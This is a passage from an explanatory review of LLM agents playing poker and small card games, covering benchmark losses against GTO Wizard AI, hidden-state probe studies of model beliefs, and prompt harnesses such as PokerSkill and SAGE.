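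The choice of opponent places a more basic limit on what a test can measure. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is a move that equilibrium play never makes and that loses chips even against a perfect opponent, such as folding the King in Kuhn poker. A frequency mistake is making an equilibrium move with the wrong probability. Against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy, frequency mistakes do not reduce a player's expected winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random. For the same reason, the equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker won no more from the player who always bluffs than from a perfect one.

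GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark measures only value mistakes. An agent could lose nothing to it and still be highly exploitable. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models they tested are exploitable. GPT-5.3, for example, raised an opening bet only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to nearly every raise and avoid losing more chips to those strong hands.

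## How models play unaided, and where their errors arise

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, loses about twice as much to GTO Wizard AI as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3, released 2 years and 9 months later, loses a quarter as much as that player. Provost and colleagues tested both models and a dozen others in March 2026, for 5,000 hands each. Li and colleagues added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April and May. The table gives luck-adjusted scores for models without tools or expert advice, alongside scores for some trivial players.

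| Player | Tested in 2026 | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | April–May | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | March | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April–May | −17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | March | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | March | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March | −22.3 | 5.1 |
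| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | March | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | March | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| *Always folds* | March | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | March | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | March | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | March | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Moves at random* | March | −284.9 | 15.1 |

A player who always folds loses less than the 75 bb/100 it posts in blinds, because it wins the small blind whenever GTO Wizard AI folds first.

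No two of the top seven rows differ by a statistically significant amount, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 plays better than GPT-5.3. All seven lost about as much as Slumbot did in 2022 (19.4 bb/100). In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that no major LLM had yet won. The table omits GPT-6 Astra, which led the tournament of generated card games, so the best models of late 2026 may lose less.

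Much of the progress comes from reasoning before the move. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 with reasoning switched off, little better than folding every hand, and 17.8 bb/100 with reasoning set to extra high. The gains shrink at the higher settings. GPT-5.3 did 2.1 bb/100 better at extra-high than at high reasoning, which is well within the margin of error, and the test cost $1,041 instead of $288. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning might hurt, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.3, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

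These losses come from value mistakes, which are moves that equilibrium play would never make. A model can go wrong when it reads the position, estimates what the opponent holds, or picks a move.

### Misread cards

GPT-5.3 misreads its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands. It typically mistakes an offsuit hand (two cards of different suits) for a suited one, or the reverse. Suited hands are worth more because they make flushes more often. The error mostly occurs before the flop and then persists through the hand. Provost and colleagues saw such errors in every LLM they tested.

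The notation may partly explain this error. The harness writes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as "Qd9s", while in poker shorthand "Q9s" means a suited queen and nine. In all five examples of the error that Provost and colleagues give, the second card is a spade, so the hand's text ends in "s". Five random offsuit hands would all fit this pattern about one time in a thousand. A developer could easily test this explanation by writing out the suits in words.

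Some errors are cruder misreadings of the cards. GPT-4 identified three fives among the shared cards as five of a kind and predicted a draw. Gemini 3 Pro listed the queen of spades twice when describing the board. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four, with two more fours on the board, but described its cards as a king and a queen that the board had not improved.

Misreading its hand cannot explain most of GPT-5.3's loss. The model lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misread about two of those hands, so each misread hand would have to cost eight big blinds to account for the whole loss. Mistaking an offsuit hand for a suited one should usually cost far less, since even suited hands seldom make a flush.

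### Reasoning about one hand at a time

An opponent sees a player's bet but not their cards, so the bet's effect depends on all the hands the player would bet with. Provost and colleagues conclude that LLMs largely ignore this and look for the best move with the cards they hold. In Kuhn poker, a player can't find the right bluffing frequency this way, because at equilibrium betting with a Jack earns the same on average as checking with it.

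The reasons the models gave for their moves are weak evidence, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences and a model may have considered ranges without mentioning them. Charts of what each model did with the 169 types of starting hand are more convincing. When first to act, GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. Its habit of reraising only with the best hands is what one would expect from a player who thinks about one hand at a time.

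A closer study of written reasoning comes from Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, who had eight models play Leduc and limit hold'em. They describe three flaws:

- **Heuristics.** Models follow rules of thumb where a professional would work with ranges, pot odds and the chance of winning.
- **Factual errors.** GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, although the hand wins about 60 per cent of the time.
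- **Moves that contradict the reasoning.** Qwen2.5-3B explained correctly that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

Dai and colleagues measured the flaws by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models, from 0 to 2 on each point. Reasoning in the style of a professional scored 2 throughout. Each cell in the table lists the number for Leduc first, then the one for limit hold'em.

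| Model | Uses theory, not heuristics | Gets facts right | Move matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 1.53 / 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 1.68 / 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.23 / 1.52 | 1.78 / 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.73 / 1.61 | 1.87 / 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 / 1.57 | 1.56 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 1.88 |

The last column is the highest for every model. By this measure, the models' reasoning is a bigger problem than their failure to act on it. The samples are small, though, and in one row GPT-4.1-mini graded its own output.

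The match results are less informative. Each pairing played 50 deals from both seats, for 100 games in total. In Leduc, all eight models lost to a CFR+ equilibrium player, by between 8 and 114 chips. If a typical game moves 4 chips, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 40 chips over 100 games. The four strongest models lost only 8 to 25 chips, so these matches cannot rank them or show that any one of them is weaker than the equilibrium player. The fact that all eight lost is better evidence that the models as a group are weaker. GPT-4.1-mini also won 41.5 and 60.5 chips against two programs trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that LLMs can beat opponents who are themselves far from equilibrium.

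### What a model's hidden state contains

A model's written reasoning may leave out information that the model has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

When an LLM processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to predict something, such as an opponent's card. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the answer, without changing the LLM, then test the probe on new games. If the probe predicts well, the hidden state contains the information in a simple form. Sobotka and colleagues applied probes to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They also asked the model directly for the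 same information.

In the simplest of the three kinds of game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The opponent picks at random, with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer. The second is a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting.

The third game, The Chameleon, is a party game with a hidden role. Four players see a category, such as historical periods, and 16 possible words. Three of them also learn which word is secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, failing that, by guessing the word. The other players therefore need clues that show they know the word without giving it away. In one example, the secret word was "industrial revolution" and the clues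 were "factory", "innovation", "steam" and "coal".

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons: the opponent's move probabilities, the equilibrium of a two-move game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' answers were more accurate for the secret word, where Sobotka and colleagues could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method. The comparisons somewhat favour the probes, because they were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models answered without practice.

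A probe might also do the inference itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw payoffs and past moves and compared it with the probes on Llama. The formula did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's move probabilities, which are nearly a count of past moves. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the type of opponent, so Llama must have done part of that calculation.

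The models' internal estimates became less reliable when the models had to combine several steps. In one test, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When each type had separate probabilities for "red" and "blue" rounds, the probes' accuracy fell below 65 per cent.

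The estimates also drifted over time. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each time the opponent plays A, the odds should change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{second type} \mid A)}{P(\text{first type} \mid A)} = \frac{0.63}{0.28} \times \frac{P(\text{second type})}{P(\text{first type})}$$

The odds in favour of the second type should therefore rise by a factor of 2.25, no matter how many rounds have passed. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The correlation between the probed updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-move games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. An agent that plays long matches may therefore be slow to notice that an opponent has changed its play.

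### Stated beliefs compared with the correct ones

Kingston and colleagues checked the beliefs of three small models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden pieces. They faced four opponents, including an equilibrium player and one that always bets. The researchers scored eight properties over nearly 1.2 million decisions.

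| Property | What a good player does | Result without memory of earlier hands |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Plays the same when the moves get new names | New names shifted up to 19 to 38 per cent of the probability, depending on the model (excluding Dark Hex) |
| Adaptivity | Improves against the same opponent over many hands | Needs memory; with it, no clear result in any of 30 tests |
| Randomisation | Loses less value than random play | Better than random in 37 of 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, worse in 9 |
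| Payoff sensitivity | Plays the same when all payoffs are rescaled | Rescaling shifted 2 to 12 per cent of the probability on average |
| Calibration | States more accurate probabilities than equal odds | Better in 30 of 41 usable combinations |
| Sequential rationality | Stays near equilibrium in positions that equilibrium play almost never reaches | Nearer than random play in 3 of 9 combinations of model and game, further away in 3 |
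| Belief | Holds correct beliefs and acts on them | 25 to 29 per cent of the probability misplaced; 39 to 53 per cent of play fits the stated belief, against 36 to 38 by chance |
| Value of information | Pays for information when it is worth the price | Readable for one model in Dark Hex: 43 per cent of the available value, against 33 to 41 for random play |

The models' beliefs were more accurate than assigning equal odds to every possibility, which would have misplaced 34 to 35 per cent of the probability. But a player who knew the initial odds and ignored every later move would have misplaced only 17 to 23 per cent. On average, then, the models' attempts to learn from the opponent's moves made their beliefs worse.

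One reason for caution is that the belief scored as correct assumes the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. A bet from the opponent that always bets carries no information, but a model that recognised this would score lower.

### From belief to move

An accurate belief helps only if the model acts on it. For the two-move games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by making the best reply to the belief decoded by the probe. This would have raised its expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. That figure includes very small gains, such as those available to a model that gives the worse move only a small probability. The size of the gain is more informative. Llama scored 34 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best reply to the opponent's true strategy scores 100. It would have scored about 97 by making the best reply to its own decoded belief.

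Part of the cause is Llama's bias toward the letter A. When A was the better move, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward A persisted even when the researchers listed B first. A harness that labels moves with letters should therefore vary the labels, or at least check whether they affect play.

Sobotka and colleagues also changed a model's beliefs directly by adding the probe's weights to its hidden state. In two-move games, about 70 per cent of trials showed the model's play moving towards how it played when the new belief was true. Chance is 50 per cent. For gpt-oss in poker, the intervention did no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed play much more but did not consistently raise payoffs, so an agent that receives good beliefs may still need help choosing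 a move.

The models that Kingston and colleagues tested also often made moves that did not fit their stated beliefs. In games where a model's moves varied with its situation, Qwen's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because the prompt for the belief described an opponent with no weaknesses and the prompt for the move did not describe the opponent.

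These findings seem to conflict with the high consistency scores in the study by Dai and colleagues, probably because the studies measure different things. Dai and colleagues compared each move with the reasoning the model wrote for it. Sobotka and colleagues told the models to reply with only a letter, and Kingston and colleagues asked for the belief separately, after the move. The gap between belief and move appears to be smaller when a model writes out its reasoning first.

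However, a model doesn't always need an accurate belief to choose a good move. In the hardest version of the opponent-type test, Llama chose the best reply 94 per cent of the time, even though the probes on it were at their least accurate. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have worked directly from the payoffs and past moves, without identifying the opponent's type.

### Too little randomness

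GTO Wizard AI often splits the same starting hand between two moves. The models do this far less, which is one reason Provost and colleagues suspect that opponents could exploit them. The scores above do not include losses from such exploitation.

A player in hold'em can hide information without randomising on any single hand. With 1,326 possible starting hands, a player can always bluff with some weak hands and never with others. The opponent cannot see the cards, so it faces the same mixture of strong and weak hands as if the player had randomised. This is impossible in Kuhn poker, because the Jack is the only hand worth bluffing with. An agent that always makes the same move with the same cards could therefore be hard to exploit in hold'em if each move covers a balanced set of hands, but GPT-5.3's reraises do not.

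In small models, the problem can be more extreme. In Kingston and colleagues' experiments at temperature 0, OLMo ignored its card in Kuhn poker, making the same move with the Jack, Queen and King whenever its seat and legal moves were the same. Mistral did the same in Leduc. But this behaviour depended heavily on the prompts and temperature. With an earlier version of the prompts, OLMo's moves in Kuhn mostly varied with its card, while Mistral's never did. Raising the temperature to 0.2 cut the number of combinations with completely fixed play from 16 to 5, out of 46 testable combinations.

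A higher temperature makes moves less predictable but does not make their probabilities correct. Those probabilities still depend on the probability the model assigns to each word, which need not match the one-in-three bluffing rate that the game requires. A developer who wants a particular mixture can have the model output the probabilities and have the harness use them to draw the move at random.

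### From small open models to frontier models

Researchers found the misread cards and unbalanced ranges by directly testing leading models of early 2026. The work on probes and on beliefs at every decision mostly used much smaller models, and researchers cannot access the hidden states of closed models. To see which findings carry over, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that need only written answers on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning.

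| Finding in open models | GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs are inaccurate | Similar to the best open model, or slightly better | Much more accurate in almost all tests |
| Accuracy falls when inference takes more steps | Also falls | Rises from one step to two |
| Updates drift away from Bayes' rule | Also drift | Drift more slowly |
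| Preference for a letter | Present, but for B | Mostly gone |

Reasoning seems to matter more than size here. Among the Qwen3 models, the 32B model did best on average, but the ranking of the 8B and 14B models varied by test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning included explicit beliefs about the opponent, which may be why the preference for a letter largely disappeared.

Kingston and colleagues' results are harder to generalize, since they tested no reasoning models and changing the prompt or temperature altered some findings. Their method is more useful to a developer than their numbers. The developer asks the agent for its belief at each decision, computes the best reply to that belief, and compares how often the agent plays that reply with how often random moves would match it.

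The gap between belief and move is also smaller in newer models, at least in the simplest games. In games with two available moves, the best reply to GPT-5.4 mini's own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of cases. With three moves, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent. No-limit hold'em offers far more moves, so a small gap in two-move games is weak evidence that the gap would be small in poker.

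## Prompting with game facts, expert rules and estimates of the opponent

Code can prevent some of these errors. It can work out what hand the model holds and put the answer in the prompt, and it can count how often an opponent bets, calls and folds. These methods change only the prompt before each move, not the model's weights, so a developer can use them with any model. PokerSkill supplies facts and expert advice about the position. Suspicion-Agent and its successors add an estimate of the opponent.

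### How PokerSkill builds a prompt

Li and colleagues released PokerSkill in May 2026 for two-player no-limit hold'em. They argue that models know the right poker ideas but pick the wrong one for the position, which they call the decision-binding problem. For example, a hand with only an ace is good enough to call with after some betting sequences and worthless after others. PokerSkill has code pick out the ideas that apply:

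1. Code labels the position. It assigns the hand to one of 23 classes, such as top pair or strong draw, and describes the shared cards, for example whether they allow a flush. It also matches the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns. In one pattern, the agent bet the flop and the turn, and the opponent called both times and then checked the river. The attached note points out that the opponent probably has no very strong hand, because such a hand would have raised earlier.
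2. Code retrieves the expert rules that match these labels. Before the flop, this is one of 12 charts of starting hands. After the flop, it is a set of general principles plus the rules for this hand class, board and betting pattern. On the river, the prompt also covers blockers, which are cards in the agent's hand that make certain strong hands less likely for the opponent.
3. Code calculates how much more betting the hand can support and lists the permitted moves, with suggested sizes.
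4. The model picks a move and an amount. If the reply is illegal, the harness plays the most cautious permitted move instead, which happened in fewer than 0.1 per cent of hands.

Experienced poker players among the paper's authors wrote all the rules. PokerSkill runs no solver during play, but it depends on solvers indirectly, because these players learned from them and the starting-hand charts contain their knowledge of equilibrium frequencies. To use the method for another game, a developer needs experts who understand that game equally well.

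### The attack and defence budget

A medium-strength hand can often profit from one bet but not from three. PokerSkill turns this idea into a budget. Each hand class *h* in context *c* starts with a number of points *B*, and each earlier bet *a* uses up *w*(*a*) of them:

$$B_{\text{left}} = B(h, c) - \sum_t w(a_t)$$

The attack budget covers the agent's own bets, and the defence budget covers the opponent's bets that the agent calls. Larger bets cost more, from 0.70 for a third of the pot to 0.85 for two thirds and 1.25 for a full pot. Li and colleagues publish only some of the 46 costs, so sums based on them are approximate.

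If the agent bets a third of the pot on the flop and two thirds on the turn, and is last to act on the river, the rules require it to bet a good hand when it has at least 1 point of attack budget left and forbid that bet when it has 0.5 or less. The table assumes one raise before the flop. "Top pair" is a private card paired with the highest shared card, and the kicker is the other private card.

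| Hand | Start | After flop bet | After turn bet | Left on the river | River rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pair, best kicker | 3.0 | 2.30 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Must bet |
| The same hand, but the river makes a flush possible | 3.0 | 2.30 | 1.45 | 0.75 | May bet or check |
| Second pair, best kicker | 1.8 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Must check |

The defence budget works the same way. Top pair with the best kicker starts with 4 defence points, enough to call bets of a third, two thirds and the full pot, which use 2.8 points in total. A fourth-highest pair starts with 1.8, so the player can call the first two bets and then has to fold. Draws, which are hands that need another card to improve, follow a different rule because their value depends on the price of seeing the next card. With a strong draw, the player may call up to four or five times the pot on the flop, depending on position, but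 only 1.5 to 1.9 times the pot on the turn.

### One hand from the first bet to the river

Li and colleagues publish the full prompts for a hand that GPT-5.5 played with PokerSkill. GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs. The opponent raised to 2.75 big blinds, GPT-5.5 reraised to 9, as the chart recommended, and the opponent called, making the pot 18 big blinds.

The flop was the seven of spades, the six of hearts and the jack of clubs, so any three or eight would complete a straight. The code classed the hand as a strong draw with an attack budget of 5 and permitted one move, a bet of a quarter of the pot. The same prompt recommended a bet of 126 per cent of the pot when a player has a strong hand and plans to bet on every street. GPT-5.5 followed the list of permitted moves and bet 5 big blinds. This used 0.45 points, and the opponent called.

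The turn was the six of clubs. The hand could now make a flush as well, and it had about 4.5 points left, but the code allowed only a check. Under its rules, the agent should bet less often when the turn card pairs the board. Both players checked. The river was the nine of hearts, which left the agent with nothing. The code reclassified the hand as trash, with a budget of 0.5, nearly all of it already used. It still allowed a large bluff, a small bet or a check, because a separate rule permits bluffing with a worthless hand on the river whatever the budget. GPT-5.5 bet 21 into a pot of 28. It reasoned that checking would almost always lose and that the opponent's check on the turn made a strong hand less likely.

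In this hand, the model could choose between kinds of move only on the river, and the budget never determined the outcome. A program that always took the first permitted move would have made the same kind of move each time, differing at most in bet size. One hand cannot show how typical this is, but a developer could find out by logging how often the code offers more than one move and how often the model chooses a move other than the first.

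### What the rules contribute and what the model adds

Li and colleagues had each agent play at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. An agent that used the rules without a model, always taking the first permitted move, lost 13.2 bb/100. The last two columns compare each PokerSkill agent with the same model on a plain prompt and with this rules-only agent.

| Model | Plain prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) | Gain over plain prompt (± standard error) | Gain over rules alone (± standard error) |
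|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 | −5.7 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 7.5 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 | 12.4 ± 5.3 | 5.2 ± 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 | 8.3 ± 7.0 | 4.5 ± 6.7 |

The rules clearly helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly better than the rules alone. These comparisons treat the paper's margins as standard errors, as its results table labels them. An appendix describes the same margins as 95 per cent intervals, which would roughly halve most of the standard errors and make Opus 4.6's gain over the rules significant too. That reading is less likely, because it would mean that luck affected each hand far less than Provost and colleagues found for GPT-5.3 in the same test.

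A program that chose more sensibly among the permitted moves, instead of always taking the first, might lose less than 13.2 bb/100, which would make the model's contribution look smaller. Li and colleagues also did not remove parts of the prompt one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the budget, the charts or a correct description of the cards. The description alone probably explains little of it, since GPT-5.3 misread only about 2 per cent of its hands.

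Li and colleagues found three recurring problems in the hands that lost the most. The model sometimes chose a poor bet size when it was right to bet. The advice for hands near the border between two classes did not quite fit. The budget also doesn't account for later betting rounds, so an agent could bet the flop and the turn, face a raise on the river, and have too little budget left to call.

All three agents lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did in 2022 (19.4 bb/100). Li and colleagues conclude that the agents compete with systems built on millions of core-hours of computing, but acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, since none of the agents played Slumbot. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 is better than Slumbot even with a plain prompt. The scores also leave out frequency mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not punish them. A direct match would settle the question, but Slumbot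 does not provide AIVAT, and Li and colleagues estimate that the 150,000 hands needed for similar precision would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per agent.

### From Suspicion-Agent to SAGE

PokerSkill gives the same advice against every opponent. This makes sense against a near-equilibrium program, but against a player who folds too often, PokerSkill wins less than it could.

Suspicion-Agent, which Guo and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023 and tested in Leduc poker, was an early attempt to have an LLM adapt to its opponent. Before moving, the agent reasons about what the other player believes and intends, which is called theory of mind. Hypothetical Minds, by Cross and colleagues, has the model write hypotheses about the opponent, compare them with the opponent's actions, and revise them. Agent-Pro, by Zhang and colleagues, instead reviews the agent's own unsuccessful decisions and looks for better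 ones.

All three rely on the model's free-form reasoning, which can be unstable. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's estimate of the probability of an opponent's next move in Leduc could range from 10 to 90 per cent in the same situation. Its agent, also called SAGE, uses code to make this estimate and adds three things to the prompt.

The first is an equilibrium strategy for the current position, such as "check 92.4%, bet 7.6%". A version of CFR that samples parts of the game computes these probabilities in advance.

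The second is a belief about what type of player the opponent is. In Leduc there are six types: loose-aggressive (plays many hands and bets a lot), tight-aggressive, the calling station (calls too often), the nit (folds too often), the maniac (bets and raises wildly) and an equilibrium player. After each game, code compares the opponent's record of checks, bets, calls, raises and folds with a profile of each type. The belief that the opponent is of type *z* is

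$$\text{belief}(z) = 0.85 \times \text{full}(z) + 0.15 \times \text{recent}(z)$$

Here "full" is the estimate from every completed game and "recent" is the estimate from the last ten. If the full estimate gives "maniac" a probability of 60 per cent and the recent estimate gives it 10 per cent, the model is given a combined estimate of 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 10 = 52.5 per cent. The heavy weight on the full record keeps the estimate steady but slow to reflect a change in the opponent's style.

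The third addition is a set of hypotheses based on past games. SAGE finds up to three earlier situations that resemble the current one and has the model write up to two hypotheses about each, such as "the opponent may be bidding its highest card". The model then discards any hypothesis that does not fit the current position or belief. Chen and colleagues chose hypotheses over ready-made lessons because they found that lessons made the model rely too heavily on past games.

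### SAGE's results in three small games

Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on DeepSeek v4 flash with its thinking mode off, using Leduc, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. The logs they cite for individual hands date from July 2026. In their version of Liar's Dice, each player hides two three-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about how many dice show a given face until one challenges the other. In Goofspiel, each player has cards numbered 1 to 5 and bids one for each of five prizes, also worth 1 to 5.

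In each game, each agent played 360 matches, 60 against each of six opponent types, with 30 of those 60 from each seat. Most of these opponents were LLMs instructed to play in a certain style. Chen and colleagues reran the older agents for this comparison, so the scores below are not from the agents' original papers.

| Agent | Leduc (chips per game) | Liar's Dice (points) | Goofspiel (points) | Tokens per game of Liar's Dice |
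|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 3,300 |
| Equilibrium probabilities only | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 6,300 |
| Opponent belief only | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 9,200 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.25 | 122,900 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.82 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 543,600 |
| Agent-Pro | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 48,200 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 | 10,800 |
| Equilibrium program, no LLM | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 | None |

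SAGE's advantage over the plain prompt is clear in Liar's Dice, where the difference of 0.28 points is about four standard errors. It is not clear in Leduc, where the difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.3 if a typical game moves 4 chips. SAGE and Hypothetical Minds are too close to tell apart in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, but SAGE used about a fiftieth of the tokens in Liar's Dice. The Suspicion-Agent row looks unreliable, because the paper gives a payoff of 0.22 in Liar's Dice, while a win rate of 72.7 per cent should give 0.45 at one point a game.

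The value of each addition depends on the game. Removing the opponent belief lowered SAGE's score by 0.97 points in Goofspiel, but by only 0.13 chips in Leduc and 0.06 points in Liar's Dice. Opponents in Goofspiel are easy to identify and exploit. SAGE identified all the types correctly within ten games. One type always bids the value of the prize, so an agent that expects this can bid a 4 for the prize worth 3 and keep its 5 for later. Removing the equilibrium probabilities lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3 in every game, and removing the hypotheses lowered it by less than 0.1 in Leduc and Liar's Dice.

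SAGE also needs a strategy close to equilibrium to do well. In Leduc, it earned 1.14 chips a game with a strategy exploitable by at most 0.01 chips. With a strategy exploitable by up to 0.5 chips, it earned 0.83, barely more than the plain prompt's 0.78. This limits the method in full hold'em, where no lookup table has a near-exact strategy for every position.

SAGE also played 60 games against each of ten other agents. The table leaves out three of these agents, including the planning agents ReTA and Strategist.

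| SAGE's opponent | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | +1.75 | +0.37 | +1.22 |
| Equilibrium probabilities only | −2.97 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Opponent belief only | −0.47 | 0.00 | +1.53 |
| Equilibrium program, no LLM | +0.50 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Suspicion-Agent | −0.25 | +0.37 | +2.65 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −1.65 | 0.00 | +1.38 |
| Agent-Pro | −0.30 | 0.00 | +1.17 |

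With only sixty games, and on the same assumption of 4 chips a game, the 95 per cent interval in Leduc is about ±1 chip, so most results in that column could be luck. SAGE's loss to the model that had only the equilibrium probabilities is too large to be luck, and SAGE won 8 per cent of those games.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

SAGE may have lost so heavily because it misjudged its opponent. Throughout the Leduc match, it classified the equilibrium-prompted model as a maniac. Against a maniac, SAGE checks good hands to invite a bluff. If the opponent's bets come from strong hands, SAGE loses chips this way. The equilibrium program did not beat SAGE, which suggests that the equilibrium-prompted model did more than follow the equilibrium probabilities. The explanation is so far plausible but unproven.

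One hand of Leduc shows the danger. SAGE held a jack, the shared card was a king, and the opponent had checked. The equilibrium strategy was to check 99.3 per cent of the time. SAGE rated the opponent most likely to be a nit, at 17.6 per cent, but equal odds across the six types would give 16.7 per cent, so the estimate gave almost no information about this opponent. The model still bet 4 chips into a pot of 2, on the grounds that a nit would fold, and it won the hand.

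The four unseen cards were one jack, two queens and one king. If SAGE checks, it splits the pot when the opponent has the other jack, so checking is worth a quarter of a chip. Suppose that the opponent folds the jack, calls with the king and folds a queen with probability *f*. Ignoring what the opponent's checks reveal, a bet is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2f - 4(1-f)\big) - \tfrac{1}{4}(4) = 3f - 2.5$$

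Compared with checking, betting gains a quarter of a chip if the opponent always folds a queen and loses 2.75 chips if the opponent never does. Betting is therefore better only if the opponent folds a queen more than 11 times in 12, so a belief barely above equal odds does not justify it.

*CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, describes an agent whose controller shifts between a cautious strategy and an exploitative one. The agent did not beat Slumbot, but a version with a win-probability calculator won much more from clearly flawed opponents than Slumbot did.

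In SAGE, the LLM decides how far to depart from equilibrium, and the harness does not limit this. In two published hands of Leduc, the LLM called a raise although the equilibrium strategy gave calling a probability of 0.0 per cent. As a simple safeguard, code can decide at the start of each hand whether to exploit the opponent. If the agent exploits with probability *p* and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy, its exploitability is at most *p* times that of the exploitative strategy. With *p* = 0.1, a strategy that could lose 2.5 chips a game on average to a worst-case opponent would lose at most 0.25. The restricted Nash response usually gives a better trade-off, but it needs a solver.

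### Whether agents that learn about each other settle down

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that in many repeated games, two players who keep revising their estimates of each other do not go on changing strategies in response to each other forever. Their play eventually stays arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

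The proof concerns players who repeat the same game against each other forever. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history, so even an opponent who is also learning has a fixed strategy to learn about. If a player's beliefs never rule out what actually happens, a classic theorem guarantees that the player's forecasts of future play become accurate. If each player also comes close to a best response to its own forecast, the result is close to equilibrium, because an equilibrium consists of accurate forecasts and best responses to them.

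LLMs do not reliably choose the best response to their beliefs, as the previous section showed. Kang therefore studies a weaker rule, posterior-sampling best response. The agent picks one possible opponent strategy at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and plays the best response to that strategy. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and probability *p*(*g*) on each opponent strategy *g*, this loses at most

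$$D = 1 - \sum_{g} p(g)^2$$

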